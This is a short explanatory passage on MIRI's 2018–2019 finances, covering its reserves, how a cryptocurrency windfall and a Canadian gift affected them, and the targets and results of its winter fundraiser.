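MIRI could afford this partly because its reserves were still healthy. In November 2018, MIRI said it had about a year and a half of reserves, based on expected spending of $4.8 million in 2019, which implies roughly $7.2 million. If MIRI had spent the same amount but received no cryptocurrency in 2017, it would have had about $4.7 million, or one year's reserves. If it had also not received the Canadian gift, it would have had about nine months' reserves. But with less money, MIRI would probably have spent less in 2018 and kept a larger share of its reserves.

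The Canadian gift also lowered MIRI's fundraising target that winter. MIRI now aimed to raise enough each year to cover the next year's ordinary spending. It had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November, so its first target was another $500,000, to match its $4.8 million estimate for 2019. It needed $1.2 million to match the top of its range, $5.5 million. The fundraiser brought in $951,817, well above the first target. Without the $1.02 million from Canada, which was included in the $4.3 million, the first target would have been about $1.5 million, and MIRI would have missed it by more than $500,000.
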